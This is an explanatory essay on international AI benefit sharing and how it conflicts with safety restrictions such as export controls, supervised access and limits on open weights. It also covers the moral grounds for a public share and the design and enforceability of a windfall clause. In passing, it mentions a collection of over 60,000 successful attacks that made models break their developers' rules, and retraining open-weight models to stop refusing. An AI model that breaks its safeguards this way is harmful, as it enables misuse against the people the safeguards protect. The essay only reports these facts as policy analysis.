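# Benefit-sharing obligations for frontier AI and their conflict with safety restrictions

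## What is benefit sharing in AI, and why can it conflict with safety restrictions?

Benefit sharing in artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate effort to give people outside the company or country that develops AI part of its benefits, as money, access to AI systems or resources for building them. Its supporters want it for different reasons. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) names among them the United Nations' advisory body on AI, which wants to promote economic development and self-determination, and Trump administration officials, who see American AI abroad as a way to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. OpenAI's 2018 charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle.

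Many of the same companies and governments also limit who may use, obtain or build the most powerful models, because such models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. Benefit sharing conflicts with these limits when it spreads the capabilities they are meant to contain. This can happen when a company shares the model itself, but not when it only gives away money.

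Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines the term by comparison with today's most advanced systems, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. Lawmakers need a firmer definition. California's statute on frontier models, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, according to a guide by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). This threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do, and it stays the same as the most advanced models improve.

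Few countries host developers at this level. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues listed mainly the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. The rest of the world gets AI largely by buying it or by downloading what others release. These channels do spread benefits, and Dennis and colleagues take seriously the possibility that they make deliberate sharing redundant, but their figures suggest that a gap remains. A ChatGPT subscription then cost $20 a month everywhere, which is at least a fifth of average income per person in low-income countries, and about a third of the world's population had no reliable internet connection.

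People who call for sharing also disagree about the basis for it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) distinguishes the moral argument that everyone should gain from such a powerful technology from international agreements that look more like deals. Its example is the Nagoya Protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which can be read as giving poorer countries benefits in exchange for their genetic resources. Unlike a moral obligation, a deal lasts only as long as both sides want what the other has.

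### What there is to share

Dennis and colleagues sort the proposals into development resources, access to systems, and financial proceeds.

Development resources are what a developer needs to make or adapt a model: computing power (often called compute), skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods. Several governments could pool computing power, as European states pool the cost of particle physics at the CERN laboratory, or a donor could pay for developers in poorer countries to rent it. Recipients can then build for their own needs. Most leading models work best in English, for instance, and a local team may care more about regional crops or diseases than a company in California does. But each resource is of little use without the others, so a data center does not help a country that has no engineers to use it.

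Access means the use of a finished model. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces (connections that let other software send requests to a model), to full publication of code, data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training, also called parameters). Whoever holds the weights can run the model. The important distinction is between structured access, where people use a model through a service the developer controls, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Discounts and subsidies can also widen access, but governments have spent little on them so far. For example, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorized nearly $8 million to help foreign buyers pay for American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

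Sharing financial proceeds means giving others part of the money AI earns. A company could give it directly, for example under a windfall clause, a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. A government could tax AI profits and increase its foreign aid, or a public body could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends. Recipients can spend cash on whatever they need most, including things unrelated to AI. But the money might not arrive. Dennis and colleagues point out that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations' long-standing aid target of 0.7% of national income.

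### The restrictions

A safety restriction is a limit that a developer or government sets on who may use, obtain or build a model, in order to prevent serious harm. Misuse safeguards apply to a model already in service. The developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, monitors its use, or checks who its users are. Limited release goes further by restricting access to chosen users or to the company itself. Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of a technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. The United States applies them to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and Japan and the Netherlands help to enforce them. These controls are part of compute governance, the wider practice of steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centers it needs. Compute governance also includes checks by cloud companies on whether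 customers are training high-risk models.

Several of these measures aim at non-proliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups. Writers on AI governance typically apply the word to chips, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) extends it to training methods, data, and models that could automate AI research. Safety is seldom the only motive. Dennis and colleagues attribute leading states' controls to economic interest as well as national security, and a country that cannot buy chips cannot easily tell which of the two motives is behind the restriction.

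### Where sharing and restriction collide

How much a form of sharing conflicts with these restrictions depends on whether it spreads a capability, whether the giver can withdraw it later, and whether it strengthens rivals. Strengthening rivals affects safety as well as national advantage, because developers who feel competitors close behind them may cut testing short to release sooner. Dennis and colleagues report this worry about both companies and states.

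| Form of benefit | Does it spread a capability? | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it strengthen rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Not by itself, though it can buy AI | Future payments only | Little, unless it funds AI development |
| Supervised service | Yes, within limits the developer enforces | Yes, at any time | Somewhat, through use and through copying |
| Downloadable weights | Yes, and users can strip the safeguards | No | Yes, any rival who can run the model |
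| Rented computing power | Yes, while the rental lasts | Yes | Yes, while the rental lasts |
| Chips | Yes, the means to train and run models | Hardly, after delivery | Yes, and most directly |

Sharing cash conflicts least with safety restrictions because it leaves them in place. A government that receives a hundred million dollars and wants advanced chips must still find someone who is allowed to sell them. But this protection is only as good as the restrictions, since the government can use the money to buy whatever is for sale.

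A supervised service spreads a capability, but the developer keeps some control over how it is used. The company can inspect requests, filter answers, keep records and cut off a customer. These controls can fail. Bengio and colleagues mention one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, each of which made a model break its developer's rules. A rival can also train its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, and closing the rival's account afterward does not remove what its model has learned.

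A developer gives up control of a model when it makes the weights downloadable. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress that a company can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse the release. It can no longer see who uses the model, and anyone with the skill can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Serving and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. The same requirements also limit who benefits, since a university in a poor country may download a frontier model and find that it cannot afford to run it.

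Chips are hard to supervise after delivery because they have so many uses. Their owner can run a medical application on them or train a new model without any safeguards. If a provider rents out computing power instead, it can adjust or end the rental. How far a provider can share computing power and still control its use depends partly on the technical features of the chips.

The moral argument for sharing does not obviously rule out settling every claim in cash, the much safer option. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, but they call this claim largely "mechanism agnostic". On their view, free or subsidized access can satisfy the claim, as can redistributed profits, so nobody is entitled to a particular model. The choice between them should take account of the risk a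 technology creates.

One remaining objection is that technology sometimes helps people more than money does, because aid tends to come with conditions and distortions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh themselves make this point, citing mobile phones, which improved livelihoods, education and public health in poor countries without those complications. The other objection is that some governments want to develop, adapt and regulate AI for themselves. Clare, Manning and Dennis concede in their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that money may not satisfy these governments. A country that receives a generous annual payment but has no engineers, chips or models still depends on whoever pays.

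Developers regard the power to cut off a service as a safety feature, but to a country that depends on the service, it is a threat. A country whose hospitals and tax offices rely on a foreign model would find it hard to refuse requests from the supplier's government. If the country holds the model's weights on its own servers, it avoids this threat because the developer cannot withdraw them, but that also makes sharing the weights dangerous.

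### Sharing benefits and sharing power

That tension underlies the distinction between sharing benefits and sharing power. A transfer is benefit sharing if it leaves the relative power of giver and recipient roughly unchanged, and power sharing if it shifts the balance markedly toward the recipient. A grant for clinics is benefit sharing, and monitored access to a model usually is too. Giving the recipient a leading model's weights is power sharing, as is giving it a veto over whether the developer may deploy its next model.

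The line is blurred because the same form of transfer can fall on either side of it. Money is the standard example of a benefit, but a very large, irrevocable stake in a leading developer's profits would let a state fund its own army or AI program. Access to models can also cross the line. A model two generations old may be harmless in a rival's hands, while the newest one, offered through the same supervised service, could speed up the rival's weapons research. Where a transfer falls depends on how much is shared, how close it is to the frontier, and whether the giver can take it back.

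Some people would also disagree that a shift in power is a side effect to avoid. Tse and colleagues list "Diffusion of Power and Benefit-sharing" as a single advantage of open weights, which includes more competition, wider participation by developing regions, and a say in governance for people outside the leading companies. People who want self-determination will not get it from sharing that leaves the balance of power unchanged. A safety official will read the same list as a description of proliferation, so the two sides can agree on every fact about open weights and still disagree about whether to release them.

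### Who goes without

Safety restrictions also limit benefit sharing, because they seldom exclude only dangerous people. Dennis and colleagues found that in January 2025, residents of Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria could not officially use ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Whatever the reason for each country's exclusion, a limit by country shuts out students and doctors along with the army. Access to chips creates an even coarser division. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the term "Compute North" for countries with priority access to AI chips and legal authority over them, and "Compute South" for those that must rent from the first group.

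A safety restriction can delay the people it is meant to protect more than the attackers it is meant to stop. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) observes that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get something similar. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the weights, distill a hosted model or use a foreign one. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's software, and who would use the model to repair it, may have none of these options. Commey assigns each group a rate λ at which it finds a substitute, so the chance that a group still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Immediate release adds, on average, that fraction of the model's usefulness to what the group would have had anyway. With Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, the average waits for a substitute are about 1.05 and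 1.43 years. After one year, release would have added about 39% of the model's usefulness to the attackers and about 50% to the defenders, if it is equally useful to both.

This does not justify release in general, because the rates are assumptions and the calculation leaves out opportunists, people with bad intentions and few means. They would probably never find a substitute, so release would give them nearly all of the AI model's usefulness. Commey also counts the irreversibility of release against it. Each of his four policies, from controlled access to minimally restricted weights, comes out best under some of the assumptions he tries. His model does show that restrictions can deny access to people on whom everyone else's safety depends.

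Restrictions can also serve the powerful. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state might impose new controls on a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax them in exchange for concessions. Even a restriction with no such motive burdens the people it excludes, while everyone benefits from the added safety. This gives the excluded a new claim that does not depend on any general duty to share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's position supports a similar conclusion, since risk may change how a developer should share but gives it no right to keep the benefit to itself. A company with good reason to withhold a model would then owe something else to those it excludes, and of the forms of sharing in the table, only cash could meet that obligation without loosening the restriction.

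## Do AI developers owe the public a share, and on what grounds?

Whether a company owes something to the people it excludes depends partly on whether it owed them anything before it excluded them. Supporters of benefit sharing give six main reasons to think it did, but these reasons differ on who is owed. Some give a claim to everyone alive, others to the taxpayers of one country or to workers who lose their jobs. A payment that settles one claim may therefore leave others unsettled.

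### Risk and unpaid inputs

The broadest argument for a public share is that developers owe compensation for risk. Someone who exposes others to a serious risk without their consent owes them something for it, even if the harm never occurs. Building very powerful AI exposes everyone to such a risk, so developers owe everyone alive a share of the gains if things go well. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the danger from superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities), so fairness requires that she also share the benefit. They generalize this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", which they think matters most where compensation would be impossible afterward, for instance because the victims would be dead or the company bankrupt.

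People impose small risks on each other all the time, and drivers do not pay every pedestrian they pass. Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging innovators for the risks they create, without crediting them for the benefits they spread, could produce worse incentives than doing neither. A developer might therefore argue that the medicines its AI helps to discover are enough compensation, but that is true only if the medicines reach the people exposed to the risk, such as villagers in Azerbaijan.

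Paying people for bearing a risk does not mean they have consented to it. If a catastrophe happens, there will be no profits to share and perhaps nobody to receive them, so a person could reasonably prefer a smaller risk to a larger payment. The argument for compensating people for risk therefore supports safety restrictions at least as much as it supports sharing.

The claim about inputs would entitle a narrower group to a share. Developers train their models on text and images that other people made, and they build on research that governments paid for. If anyone who profits from another person's contribution owes a return on it, then developers owe something to the people whose work is in the training data and to the taxpayers who funded the research. Dennis and colleagues report that some of the largest known training sets contain more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words),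 about as much text as 128 million books. They describe a proposal for public data trusts, which would license data to developers and receive a percentage of the revenue from the resulting models.

This claim is easier to defend for contributors as a group than for each individually. If a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue paid a tenth of it into such a trust, the $3 billion would come to about $23 per book, spread over the equivalent of 128 million books. Removing any one book would barely change the model, though there would be no model without the books as a group. Developers have also already paid some contributors, by licensing part of their data and hiring people to label it. And developers increasingly train on synthetic data generated by other models, which also learned from human writing, but it is hard to tell whose.

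AI developers may owe the public a share because they used publicly funded research and people's online writing. A company can reply that governments publish research so that anyone may use it, and that it owes no more for reading a paper than a student does. This reply is weaker for training data, because people who posted their writing online before these models existed could not have agreed to this use. The argument also gives little basis for sharing with people who have never written anything online and whose governments funded no AI research, including many of the world's poorest people.

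### The common good and the value of a dollar

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's common good principle also applies to AI developers. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he proposed that people should build superintelligence only for the good of every human being and in keeping with ethical ideals that most people hold. *Superintelligence 28*, an online summary of the relevant chapter, says he raised the principle early because people find it easier to agree on sharing while they do not know who will gain most.

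Bostrom later developed this argument with Dafoe and Flynn. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence. Most people value each extra dollar less than the one before, so they would give up a small chance of enormous wealth to avoid ending up with nothing. If ten countries each had a one-in-ten chance of winning a trillion dollars, each should prefer a guaranteed hundred billion. Everyone therefore has reason to agree now that whoever succeeds will share with all of humanity, much as people buy insurance.

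But people have to buy insurance before they know who will need it. Few countries host frontier developers, and a government that already expects its own companies to win has little reason to agree to share the gains. The argument then rests on what everyone would have agreed to, and a company can object that it never did agree. The principle also leaves open how large each person's share should be and whether cheap products would count toward it.

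It has still had practical influence. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe agrees that the windfall clause serves the common good principle and says that the clause's name comes from Bostrom's book. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) has since set out another route to inclusion, in which corporations would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) under a framework that encourages people around the world to own their shares. That helps people who have savings to invest, which the girl in Azerbaijan probably does not.

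The argument from poverty starts from the fact that an extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists often assume, for simplicity, that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, which would make it worth a hundred times as much to someone who lives on $1,000 a year as to someone who lives on $100,000. AI may make a small number of shareholders extremely rich. People who can do a great deal of good at little cost to themselves should do it, so these shareholders should give part of their gains to the world's poorest people. This argument does not depend on any agreement, real or hypothetical. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) includes the declining value of extra money among its reasons for wanting AI companies to commit profits in advance.

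The same reasoning applies to an oil company or a bank, so it does not show that AI developers in particular owe anything. AI might differ in the size of its gains. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output could pay every person $40,000 a year. They argue that in a world that rich, it matters most that generosity does not fall to zero. If a state could give everyone on earth an excellent quality of life with 0.1% of its output, the difference between giving 1% and 10% would matter far less than the difference between giving nothing and 0.1%. O'Keefe and colleagues note that redistribution can weaken people's incentive to earn, but a levy that small would hardly do so. Because this growth has not happened, the argument better supports a promise that takes effect if it does than a large payment now.

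### Workers and countries that live by cheap labor

AI may also enrich its owners by doing work that other people depend on for a living. If those people lose their livelihoods through no fault of their own, and the owners gain from the same change, the owners should compensate them for part of the loss. By extension, the owners also owe compensation to countries whose economies depend on low wages.

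The number of such workers will depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace human labor with automated labor. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that if it is below one, people and machines complement each other, and wages rise even as automation spreads. If it is above one, firms can switch to machines, and the share of income that goes to wages falls. Dennis and colleagues describe the long-run effect of past automation as positive for workers and consumers overall, but they cite research finding that productivity rose and workers' share of income shrank in American industries and regions that adopted more industrial robots. They also cite research attributing more than half of the change in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2020 to automation.

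Poorer countries could lose from automation because many of them grew by making things with cheap labor, which automation makes less of an advantage. O'Keefe and colleagues quote an analysis that describes this as half of a "double whammy", the other half being that global supply chains leave manufacturers less able to replace other inputs with unskilled workers. Even if automation reaches rich countries first, people who lose their jobs there will buy fewer goods from abroad.

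Yet businesses put their rivals' employees out of work all the time, and few people think the first carmakers owed money to stable hands. The usual justification is that displaced workers find other jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that in the future they might not, because AI could do every productive task better and retraining could take longer than the new skill stays useful. In that case, the comparison with stable hands would fail. Experts disagree about whether this will happen, so this claim to a share is conditional too.

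It is also unclear why the developer alone should pay. When a call center replaces its staff with an AI model, the call center saves their wages, its clients may pay less, and the developer collects a fee that could be the smallest of the three gains. A tax on everyone who profits would fit the argument better than a duty on AI developers alone.

### What the companies promised

Developers' own statements are harder for them to reject than the arguments above, which they can dismiss as other people's moral theories. Besides OpenAI's 2018 charter, which includes a principle of broadly distributed benefits, Dennis and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's mission to "ensure AI benefits everyone" and Anthropic's stated purpose of developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Someone who makes a public promise, and gains because others believe it, ought to keep it. These companies therefore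 owe what they said they would deliver to whoever they named as beneficiaries, usually humanity.

Companies can gain a good deal from such promises. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. An engineer who accepted less pay because she believed in a company's mission has relied on its promise in a way a stranger has not, so she arguably has the better claim.

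The argument's weakness is that the promises specify so little. A company can claim that it benefits everyone by selling a good product. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows it to balance its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose, but Dennis and colleagues point out that this status does not oblige it to give away profits above any level. They also cite reports that OpenAI planned to abandon its profit cap. A company that never promised anything would owe nothing on this ground, so the argument puts the heaviest burden on the companies that showed the most concern.

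### Taxes, consumers' gains and free models

One objection to these claims is that companies already share their profits by paying taxes. This is a good objection to some of them. If American taxpayers funded research that an American company used, and their government taxes the company's profits, they have received a return. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that taxes mainly benefit citizens of the country that collects them, and that government spending tends to do less good per dollar than the best charities. The comparison with the best charities is a little unfair, since most donations do not go to them. But they are right about borders. A garment worker in a country without AI companies gets nothing from American corporate tax except through foreign aid, and few wealthy countries meet their aid targets.

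Another objection is that users receive most of the value of an innovation, rather than the companies that develop it. The standard evidence is the economist William Nordhaus's work on Schumpeterian profits, his term for the part of an innovation's return that a firm keeps as profit. Suppose a new process cuts the cost of a product from $10 to $9. While the inventor can still charge $10, it keeps the whole dollar. Once competitors copy the process and the price falls to $9, customers get the dollar. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) estimates these profits for the American economy outside farming and for major industries, and concludes that firms captured only a tiny fraction of what society gained. Cafe Hayek's post *That's One Heckuva Rate of Return, People* (2018) draws on the 2004 version of the study, which covers 1948 to 2001, and puts the public's share at about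 98%. It presents this as proof that socialism isn't needed to make businesses serve the public.

The estimate can't support that conclusion, because it is an average over half a century of American business, and AI could turn out less competitive. O'Keefe and colleagues give reasons to expect a few dominant firms, such as the low cost of serving each extra customer and the advantage of holding many kinds of data, though they add that economists do not agree on this. Two percent could also be a lot of money. If AI added $20 trillion of value a year, it would be $400 billion. And benefits to customers do not settle what developers may owe other people. A bakery has to pay for its flour even if people love its bread, and cheaper software does not make up for a worker's lost salary.

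Still, if the estimate is right and users get most of the value, access to the technology is worth far more than a share of the developer's profits. If safety restrictions shut a country out, paying it a share of those profits would leave it without the larger part of the benefit.

Some people's argument that deliberate sharing is redundant, because falling prices and free models will spread AI anyway, is weakened by the large gap in affordability that remained in early 2025. Dennis and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and that API prices for leading models were dropping quickly. But in January 2025, a moderate month's use of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a million tokens in and a million out) still cost about $18, roughly 9% of monthly economic output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia.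 The price would have had to fall to about a dollar to bring the Ethiopian figure down to 1%.

Those percentages are from early 2025, and with prices falling that fast, they probably overstate what the same capability costs now. But if each new model starts out expensive, poorer users will always be using an older one. That may be fine for a student, but it could ruin a company whose foreign competitors have the latest model.

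The low prices may also end if the market becomes less competitive. Dennis and colleagues cite reports that some leading developers were operating at a loss, and suggest they may have been keeping prices down to win users. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) still thought AI's current path risked excluding billions of people from meaningful access to its benefits. The redundancy objection is plausible for everyday uses of AI, but it does not answer the claims for unpaid inputs or for lost wages, which free access to a chatbot does not replace.

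### The objection to the word "sharing"

Other critics think that the demand for benefit sharing concedes too much. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that "sharing" may mirror dependency and that "benefits" seems to deny the "extractive roots" of the profits. They are concerned about what they call the Global Majority, roughly the countries outside the rich world, where most people live. Sharing means giving away what is rightfully one's own, but if the profits come partly from other people's data and labor, paying those people is closer to giving them what they are owed. Open Future's *Democratizing AI* (2024) similarly lists "digital extractivism" among the results of concentrating AI in a few companies and countries.

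A government might become dependent by closing its own language-technology program because a foreign company offers a better model for free, and then have no replacement when the offer ends. Dennis and colleagues, who favor sharing, accept that withdrawing a benefit can leave a country more vulnerable than if it had never received one. They also mention conditions that would prevent independence, such as a ban on developing competing models or a requirement to use the donor's cloud service. Similarly, many technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, came with intellectual property clauses that made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology.

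Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that earlier benefit-sharing efforts, such as those over genetic resources and outer space, rarely reduced imbalances of power. They expect the same of AI, because the United States and China use offers of AI to compete for allies. They propose that countries seeking a share rely on bargaining power. They suggest, for instance, that India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market, could demand both access to frontier models and the means to build such models at home.

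The criticism is strongest on dependence. Wiaterek and Snoeij assert more than they show about extraction, a charge that fairly describes taking people's writing without asking but fits hiring engineers at high salaries poorly. Their remedy is also incomplete, because India can bargain only as a market whose customers companies want, and a small, poor country has little to offer them, although its moral claim may be stronger. Unless countries like India negotiate on behalf of others, bargaining will mostly help those that already have some power.

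### Money, access or a say in decisions

Open Future separates four possible meanings of democratizing AI: wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of the benefits, and shared governance. Different arguments for a public share support different goals on this list.

Money can settle the claims of data contributors, taxpayers and displaced workers, because they have lost a fee, a return on public investment or a wage. It can also meet claims based on poverty, since poor people often need food or medicine more than they need AI. None of these claims is a reason to demand access to a restricted model. The common good principle and the companies' promises do not specify what form the benefit must take, so a developer could honor them with cash when access would be dangerous.

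Under the argument from risk, people who face a danger they did not agree to have a claim to be asked about it, which money cannot fully satisfy. Bostrom and colleagues list consent and political participation among the principles that the arrival of superintelligence could undermine. Critics of dependence also want the public to have a say, for the sake of self-government. How far this conflicts with safety restrictions depends on who has the say and what they want. A vote on whether a company may release a model does not itself give anyone the model, and voters who bear the risk without earning the profits might choose stricter limits than the company would. But some governments would use their vote to press for looser limits on what they themselves may obtain.

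Claims to access conflict most directly with safety restrictions. They come mainly from countries that want to avoid dependence or fear losing their industries to competitors with better AI. Cash could replace the income from a lost industry, but not the industry itself. An older or closely supervised model would be good enough for many purposes, but it might not let these countries keep up with foreign rivals. If it doesn't, they are asking for the same capabilities that safety restrictions withhold.

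## How would a windfall clause work, and would companies keep to it?

A windfall clause would turn a company's general promise to benefit humanity into a contract that sets how much the company must pay if its profits become enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues published the proposal in January 2020 to start a debate, and said they were not very confident that companies ought to adopt it. One attraction is that it needs no new law. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes it as a middle-ground approach for a future in which taxes fail to capture the profits of a dominant AI company.

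A company that signs the clause takes on an obligation to pay a distributor, an organization that uses the money for humanity's benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall roughly as annual profits, before income tax, of at least 1% of gross world product, the total value of what the world economy produces in a year. They found no company that had ever earned that much.

Companies have to make the promise early, while a windfall is still unlikely. In the shorter version of their paper, O'Keefe and colleagues say they want the clause in effect before any company has a serious prospect of such profits. A company that signs at that stage gives up little on average, and it can use the promise at once to attract engineers and reassure governments. Once a company expects to earn a trillion dollars a year, it has far more to lose by signing and can also afford to lobby against a tax.

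Early signing still leaves a selection problem. Directors have a duty to their shareholders, so they will sign more readily if they expect to pay less. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company's willingness to sign is therefore evidence that it is less likely to earn a windfall. Many companies could sign the clause while the one that eventually earns the windfall does not.

### What a company would owe

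O'Keefe and colleagues give six aims for the formula that sets the payments. Outsiders should be able to check easily whether a company has paid what it owes (transparency). The amount should depend on the size of the world economy, because a profit that looks enormous today may look modest in 2060 (scale-sensitivity). It should also be large enough to help with the problems that justify the clause, such as mass unemployment (adequacy). A company should start making small payments before it reaches a windfall, so that it cannot easily claim later that its promise was not serious (pre-windfall commitment). A company that earns more should always have more left after the payments (incentive alignment), and signing should not put it at a severe disadvantage to rivals that have not signed (competitiveness).

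They illustrate these aims with brackets that work like income tax, where each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profits in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
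| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |

The company owes $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. That would give ten billion people about $49 each for the year. The money would help much more if the distributor concentrated it on the poorest.

The same brackets would take very little from today's most profitable AI businesses. The chipmaker Nvidia (2026) reported $141.45 billion in pre-tax income for the fiscal year ending in January 2026, up from $84 billion the year before. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts gross world product for 2025 at $118.176 trillion. A company owes nothing on profit up to 0.1% of that, or $118.176 billion, which leaves $23.274 billion of Nvidia's income in the 1% bracket. If Nvidia had signed, it would owe about $233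 million, which is 0.16% of its profit, or roughly three cents for each person alive.

Even this figure depends on how the clause measures the world economy. Using the IMF's 2026 projection of $126.295 trillion, the payment drops to about $152 million. The IMF's 2025 total adjusted for price differences between countries is $210 trillion, and on that measure Nvidia would owe nothing. A contract would have to name the measure in advance.

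Nvidia's profits would have to grow more than eightfold, to about $1.18 trillion, before the 20% rate applied. Nvidia reported operating income of $53.8 billion for the next quarter, about two and a half times as much as a year earlier. Four such quarters would total about $215 billion, and the payment would still be under $900 million.

O'Keefe and colleagues intend payments at this level to be small, so that both sides can practice before much money is involved. The 1% rate is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. But the brackets also mean that the clause targets concentrated profits rather than AI profits in general. If ten companies each earned $1.1 trillion in today's economy, they would together owe about $98 billion. If one company earned the same $11 trillion, it would owe nearly $2 trillion. The clause would therefore raise about a twentieth as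 much to help workers who lost their jobs to the ten companies, even though they would be no better off than workers who lost theirs to the one.

### Whether directors may sign

The law limits how much of a company's money its directors can give away. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there usually defer to directors' judgment about what benefits the company, including gifts that earn it goodwill, but they require the gifts to be reasonable. As a guide, they look at the federal tax code, which lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income, but they don't treat 10% as a strict limit. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the courts let a gift to a museum stand without deciding whether it was worth 7% of the company's net income, as one side said, or at least 15%, as the other did.

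A windfall payment could exceed 10%, so the legal case depends on when a court assesses the cost. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the court should assess it as of the day the company signs, when the payment is only a remote possibility. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running such a small company, but nobody knew at the time that the options would be worth so much.

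To show how small the expected cost could be, they suppose that a company has a 1% chance of reaching the profits in their example by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise has an expected cost of $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash.

This argument is weaker now that companies and investors plan for very large AI profits. If the chance of a windfall were 10% and the first payment ten years away, the same method would give a cost of about $170 billion, which directors could hardly call a routine expense. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves say that signing would not breach the directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent".

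A company could probably still sign a windfall clause. Under the illustrative brackets, the payment stays below 10% of profits until profits pass about 1.9% of gross world product, which is currently roughly $2.3 trillion a year. A court could therefore find many windfall payments reasonable even if it looked only at the amount. Signing is also easier to justify for a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, which need not serve only its shareholders. But the directors of an ordinary company would now have to show that the company gets something substantial in return.

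O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signing the clause would protect a company politically. A company with trillions in profit, in a country with mass unemployment, might otherwise face punitive taxes or expropriation. This benefit is uncertain, since a private contract cannot stop a government from taxing the same profits. If the tax rate on profits in the top bracket were 60%, and the company could not deduct its donations, the tax and the clause together would take $1.10 of each extra dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues propose allowing an independent body to let a well-designed tax replace the clause, which would avoid this problem.

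A signed clause also becomes harder for shareholders to challenge after a few years. Delaware courts generally allow three years for a claim that directors breached their duties, starting at signing, whether or not shareholders know about the breach. Shareholders of a company that signed in 2020 would have had until 2023 to sue. If a company signs in December 2026, its shareholders will have until December 2029, when they may know much more about what the promise will cost them.

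The text of Chinese company law is more encouraging, because it requires businesses to "bear social responsibilities". But O'Keefe and colleagues note that nobody can enforce this provision, and that they are not experts in Chinese law.

### Whether the company would pay

American courts can enforce a promise to donate, especially if someone has relied on it, as a distributor would by hiring staff and preparing programs because of the clause. The harder problem is that a company with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake will look for a way to avoid paying.

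O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the obvious ways a company could avoid paying. A company could assign its profits to a subsidiary that never signed, but the clause can bind the parent company and count the profits of the whole group. It could try to pay shareholders first, but the law allows dividends only out of what remains after a company accounts for its debts, including what it owes under the clause. It could also sell its AI to a company that has not signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the seller.

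A company can also keep its profits low by spending more. A developer that spent all its revenue on researchers and computing power could come to dominate the industry and owe nothing. Basing the clause on the company's market value would help, since managers cannot push the share price down without angering shareholders. But then a company might have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

Another option is to pay the distributor in non-voting shares. This would also address the worry that investors will prefer companies that have not signed. A company that needed money could issue new shares whose holders would be paid from its profits before the distributor.

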